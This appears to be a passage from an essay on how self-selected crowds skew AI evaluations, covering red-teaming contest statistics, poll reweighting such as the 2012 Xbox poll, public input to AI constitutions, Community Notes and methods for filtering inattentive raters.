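Security specialists can reasonably reply that they need the best attackers, not a cross-section of the public. If an AI agent reveals a patient's records, the failure is the same whoever causes it, and a program can often confirm that it happened. One tester with a 50% chance of finding a flaw is about as likely to find it as a group of 13 or 14 independent testers who each have a 5% chance. The contests support this view, since a skilled few did much of the important work, as they seem to do in prediction markets.

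The argument is strongest when everyone knows what counts as a breach. The Gray Swan contests set 44 and 41 scenarios with defined goals, so participants looked for new ways to cause failures that the organisers had already listed. Even a brilliant attacker in such a contest won't report that the chatbot gives teenagers bad advice about dieting, because the organisers haven't asked about it.

Different failures also take different skills to find. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees described asking a model in English and Chinese whether long use of a phone would harm their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Finding that fault required someone who could read both answers and thought to compare them, but it required no hacking skill.

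Another reply is that software can do the searching. An automated tester can try millions of prompts without getting bored, and it can write in languages that no volunteer speaks. It can therefore raise some of the zeros in the formula, which recruiting more of the same people can't do. This advantage grows as models improve.

But people still choose where most automated searches begin. Of the 76 articles that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 reused an existing list of risks. A person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues examined a widely used dataset with more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same ones. A program that produces a million variations of such a list covers the listed risks more thoroughly but may never reach a risk the list omits.

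In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. Better models may since have fixed many of these problems, but even an accurate tool would have to apply somebody's definition of harm, and people from different groups don't always agree on one.

### Why few finds don't mean few failures

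Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its chatbot has a particular failure, and a red team of 100 testers then reports finding nothing. How much that report should lower the company's estimate depends on how many of the testers could have found the failure. If each of the 100 had a 5% chance of finding it, the probability that it exists drops from 50% to 0.6%. If only ten had that chance and the rest had none, the probability drops to 37%. If no tester could have found it, the probability stays at 50%.

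The number of failures found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Suppose two chatbots each have 20 failures, and every tester has a 5% chance of finding each one. Ten testers will find about eight failures in the first chatbot, and 100 testers will find nearly all 20 in the second. Someone who compares only the two lists could wrongly conclude that the second chatbot is less safe.

Dividing the number of failures found by the number of attempts helps, but the result depends on what counts as an attempt. In the second Gray Swan contest, participants succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those they submitted for judging. Neither figure is the rate at which users would run into trouble, because the contest gave attackers more information than they would normally have and the organisers asked companies to switch off their extra safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues warn that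 such rates don't measure a model's security in real use.

A low attack success rate can also hide broad weaknesses. Participants succeeded in only about 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts.

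If testers keep working but new finds become rare, they have probably found most of the failures they are able to find. The rate of new finds gives no sign of failures that only people outside the group could have found. In this contest, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts for every model. That shows the models remained breakable, but not that testers kept discovering new kinds of failure, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted slightly reworded attacks again.

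## What can correct for who turned up?

An organiser who fears that testers have missed a failure can recruit different testers. An average or a vote is harder to correct, because every judgment from an overrepresented group has already shifted the result. The organiser can reweight the judgments, ask people who didn't volunteer, combine the judgments differently, or try to tell good judges from bad ones.

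### Reweighting a skewed crowd

Suppose heavy users make up 20% of a chatbot's users and casual users the other 80%. Of 1,000 people who rate it, however, 600 are heavy users and 400 are casual. The chatbot pleases 80% of the heavy raters and 50% of the casual ones, so 68% of all raters approve. Post-stratification replaces each group's share of the raters with its share of the users:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

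This is the same as counting each heavy user's rating as a third of a rating and each casual user's as two. The price is some precision. Weighted ratings are about as informative as an unweighted sample of size

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which here is 600 instead of 1,000.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who rate have the same opinions as people who don't. Suppose the chatbot pleases 65% of casual users, but the unhappy ones rate more often, so only 50% of casual raters approve. True approval is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 65%, or 68%. The raw figure was right by luck, because the excess of heavy users among raters offset the excess of unhappy casual users. Weighting corrects only the first, so its estimate is 12 points too low. In the covariance formula, weighting removes the covariance between groups but not the covariance within them.

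### The Xbox poll of 2012

Weighting can correct for a very unrepresentative crowd if the organiser knows enough about its members. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues describe a poll they ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

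Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. That left an average of two respondents per cell, far too few to estimate each cell separately, so they used multilevel regression, which estimates a sparse cell partly from similar ones. For example, the estimate for older Democratic women in Ohio draws on responses from older Democratic women elsewhere and from other people in Ohio. They then weighted each cell's estimate by the cell's share of voters in the 2008 exit polls.

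On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's national share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. The median error across the states and the District of Columbia was 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues wrote up the poll after the election, so they already knew the result, but they took the weights from 2008 so that a forecaster could have used the method at the time. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild later reported in *Non-Representative Surveys* (2017) that a single adjusted poll of this kind was at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls, and far cheaper.

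The size of the Xbox sample mattered because weighting requires a sample with some members of every group. Women were only 7% of the sample, but that still meant thousands of women, whereas a sample of 1,000 with the same share would have had 70.

### When Democrats stopped replying

The adjustment also depended on the political questions. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the answers of 83,283 Xbox users who had taken part before the first presidential debate, which commentators thought Obama had lost. When they weighted the data only by demographic traits and state, it showed Obama's support falling steeply after the debate, as most media polls did.

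But Democrats had become less willing to reply. Among white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, for example, Republicans made up a larger share of respondents after the debate than before it. Weighting by age, sex, race and education could not correct this, because the Democrats who replied and those who didn't belonged to the same demographic cells. When Gelman and colleagues added party, ideology and past vote to the cells, most of the swing disappeared.

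Conventional polls showed signs of the same problem. In Pew's surveys, a nine-point lead for Obama turned into a tie, while the share of respondents who recalled voting for him in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%. Each survey used a new sample, so the debate might have changed how people remembered their votes. The Xbox data rule out that explanation, because users had stated their party when they registered.

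A chatbot company could weight ratings by country, subscription or hours of use, because it has these figures for all its users. It doesn't have figures for how many users like flattery, or how many feel the kind of irritation that makes someone press thumbs-down. Where such traits affect both whether people rate and what rating they give, this weighting will leave much of the skew in place.

### Asking people who did not volunteer

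An organiser can choose whom to ask instead of adjusting the ratings afterwards. In a random draw, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, though people can still refuse. For a quota sample, the organiser recruits willing people until there are the right number of each age, sex or region. Quotas and weighting both assume that willing people think like unwilling people in the same group.

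In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a quota sample to write a constitution, a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge answers during training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match people by race using the company's records. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier unfiltered trial had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded many people with little interest in AI.

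Participants proposed principles and voted on those proposed by others. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable proposals, which left 275 statements. They then kept the best-supported statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

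Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that the choice of constitution changes a model, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. It doesn't show that the sampling mattered, because nobody repeated the exercise with volunteers to see whether they would write a different constitution.

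In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers per prompt for five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges made the sample less representative. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may be inflated, since OpenAI chose the prompts and trained the ranking model partly on human preference data.

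OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, lists one accepted change, a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician or party. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular voters, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither at that stage, because of the risk of mass political targeting and the need for better safeguards. Those reasons may be sound, but a representative sample can only advise when the company makes the final decision.

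In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good answers from the same exercise, some written in advance and others by participants. They tested scores based on these criteria with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The criteria therefore predicted new people's preferences modestly better than chance, but those people had also agreed to take part. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shortened version, which keeps up to four criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

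It is unclear how much any of this has changed the models people use. Anthropic added a principle on disability from the public exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, goes slightly too far in concluding that public input does not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. But in January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with *Claude's Constitution*, which credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own models should draft, test and revise a constitution with public participation. The proposal has no results yet.

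Companies still use open invitations. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude users in 159 countries accepted an invitation to talk to an AI interviewer. Responses from a group this large and varied are useful for finding a wide range of hopes and fears, but much less useful for estimating what share of all users has a particular fear.

### Choosing conversations at random

A company can also ask users to rate conversations it picks at random, as Arena does when it turns a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons. Users then decide only whether to answer when asked, not which conversations to rate.

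How much this helps depends on how many people answer. Suppose a company asks for ratings after 10,000 random conversations and gets 4,000, of which 70% are favourable. True approval could be anywhere from 28%, if all the silent users were unhappy, to 88%, if they were all happy. If only 0.6% of users had replied, as with the buttons on Google's coding assistant, the range would be 0.4% to 99.8%. Offering some of the silent users a reward for replying would narrow the range and show whether they differ from those who replied at once.

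Sampling conversations at random still gives heavy users more influence than sampling users at random would. The company can also choose when to ask. Asking a month later could show whether advice turned out well, which an immediate thumbs-up can't, though fewer people would probably answer.

### Correcting many ratings with a few good ones

Good ratings are expensive, so a company might want to combine a few of them with a mass of cheap, skewed ones. Simply mixing the two leaves most of the bias in place. Survey statisticians have long used a better method:

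corrected average = cheap average in the large set − average of (cheap rating − good rating) in the small set

Suppose a reward model trained on volunteers' thumbs-up ratings predicts that users would like 65% of a million answers. The company picks 1,000 of these answers at random and has a properly drawn sample of users rate them. The reward model predicts 66% approval for these 1,000 answers, but the sample likes only 52%. The model therefore overestimates approval by 14 points, and subtracting that from 65% gives a corrected estimate of 51% for the million answers.

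The correction works best when the reward model's ratings are all wrong by about the same amount. If the good ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected estimate from 1,000 good ratings is as precise as an estimate from about 2,800 good ratings alone. If the errors vary more than the good ratings do, the company would do better to discard the reward model's ratings.

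Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this correction into the training of a language model. Their large set of ratings comes from AI judges, which tend to favour long answers and answers from models like themselves. When the answers in the small set come from a different model, the researchers reweight those answers to resemble the ones in the large set. Their methods improved results in summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, and in all three came close to training on clean labels, though some of those labels came from a model used in place of people. The same approach should work for volunteers' ratings, but any skew in the small sample carries over into the corrected result.

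### Requiring opponents to agree

A rule for combining judgments can also reward agreement between groups that usually disagree. Suppose 80% of a crowd is left-leaning and 20% is right-leaning, and the crowd votes on two statements.

| | Left approves | Right approves | Whole crowd approves | Group-aware consensus | Community Notes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
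| Statement B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.45 |

In a plain vote, A beats B. Group-aware consensus, the rule Huang and colleagues used for the public constitution, multiplies the groups' approval rates, so B wins easily. The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so if the crowd were evenly split, A's overall approval would fall to about 53% but both consensus scores would stay the same. The rule therefore corrects for one side turning up in greater numbers, provided that those who turn up are typical of their side.

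Community Notes, a system on the social network X, applies the same idea to fact-checking. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A method called matrix factorisation then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

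Nobody tells the program who is on the left or right. It infers each rater's viewpoint from which notes that person likes, and each note's slant from who likes it. The score is the approval left over once viewpoint has explained as much as it can. In the table, the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are +1 for the left and −1 for the right. Statement A then needs a score of 0.225 and a slant of 0.425, since 0.3 + 0.225 + 0.425 is 0.95 and 0.3 + 0.225 − 0.425 is 0.10. B needs a score of 0.45 and no slant. In the published version of the algorithm, a note appears publicly if it scores at least about 0.40, so B would appear and A would not. (The real program also penalises large values, which pulls scores toward zero.)

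The volunteers are partisan. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in 2022 that early contributors were more likely to call a political opponent's post misleading and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Partisanship predicted their judgments far better than the content of the posts did. Notes that pass the test can still be very accurate. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, judged about 97% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

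The drawback is that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. Those that did took about two weeks on average in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Most false posts have stopped spreading by then. Another 2025 study, by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, found that reposts dropped by nearly half once a note appeared, but that late notes had much less effect.

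Some of the missing notes were poor, and others were probably accurate but unwelcome to one side. The rule also doesn't filter out mistakes that both sides make. For the public constitution, a statement needed a consensus score of about 0.72, which with two groups means about 85% approval in each. Principles that meet this threshold show what people agree on, but the company still has to decide the disputed questions.

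### Which raters are paying attention?

Some volunteers press a button without reading the answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. The company takes one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a given user should pick it with probability

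½ + attentiveness × (μ − ½)

where attentiveness runs from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. Suppose μ is 74%. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so the company can separate most of the two kinds without checking a single answer.

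Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. When μ was 74%, the trained model beat the original in 64% of comparisons, compared with 60% when they trained on everyone's choices. With two copies of the same model, μ was 50%, careful and careless users looked alike, and filtering didn't help.

Real users differ in taste as well as carefulness, but the simulated users differed only in carefulness, because a single reward model supplied every careful judgment. The filter would remove someone who reads every word but likes the weaker model's style half the time, because their votes would look exactly like random clicks. The method could make an unrepresentative crowd even less representative. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help only if people with the same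 tastes end up in the same group.

### When the minority knows better

The surprisingly popular method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, is designed to detect knowledge rather than attention. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 65% of the crowd say yes, and they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that this is easy to get wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

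0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%

Only 65% said yes, so "no" was more popular than people predicted, and the method correctly picks it even though most people got the question wrong. In Prelec, Seung and McCoy's experiments, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The method can tolerate a good deal of self-selection. With these predictions, "no" wins as long as more than 12.5% of the crowd know the answer. If only 5% do, people predict on average that 89% will say "yes", but 95% actually do, so the wrong answer wins. People must also predict the answers of the crowd that actually replies. If fans of a product predict what the general public thinks but the organiser counts only the fans' answers, their enthusiasm will look like hidden knowledge. On a matter of taste, an unexpectedly popular answer is no more correct than any other.

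### Matching the remedy to the target

The remedies in the table, unlike betting, don't need a later event to settle who was right, but each works much better for some targets than for others.

| Remedy | A fact | A population's preferences | A system's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by group | Helps if groups err in opposite directions | Works if the groups' true sizes are known and silent members think like the others | Can't add a failure that nobody reported |
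| Random or quota sample of people | May dilute the experts | Best choice if most people reply | Finds common failures, but few that need special skill |
| Ratings of random conversations | Helps only if users can judge accuracy | Works for users, not for the wider public | Finds everyday failures that users notice |
| Small good sample to correct a large one | Works if experts check the small sample | Works if the small sample is representative | Corrects estimates of how common a known failure is |
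| Agreement across groups | Filters out partisan errors, but not shared ones | Finds common ground and hides disputes | Can discard a harm that only one group recognises |
| Estimates of attentiveness | Removes random answers | May remove people with unusual tastes | Little use if someone checks every report |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Can rescue an informed minority | Unsuitable | May help decide whether a reported answer is false |
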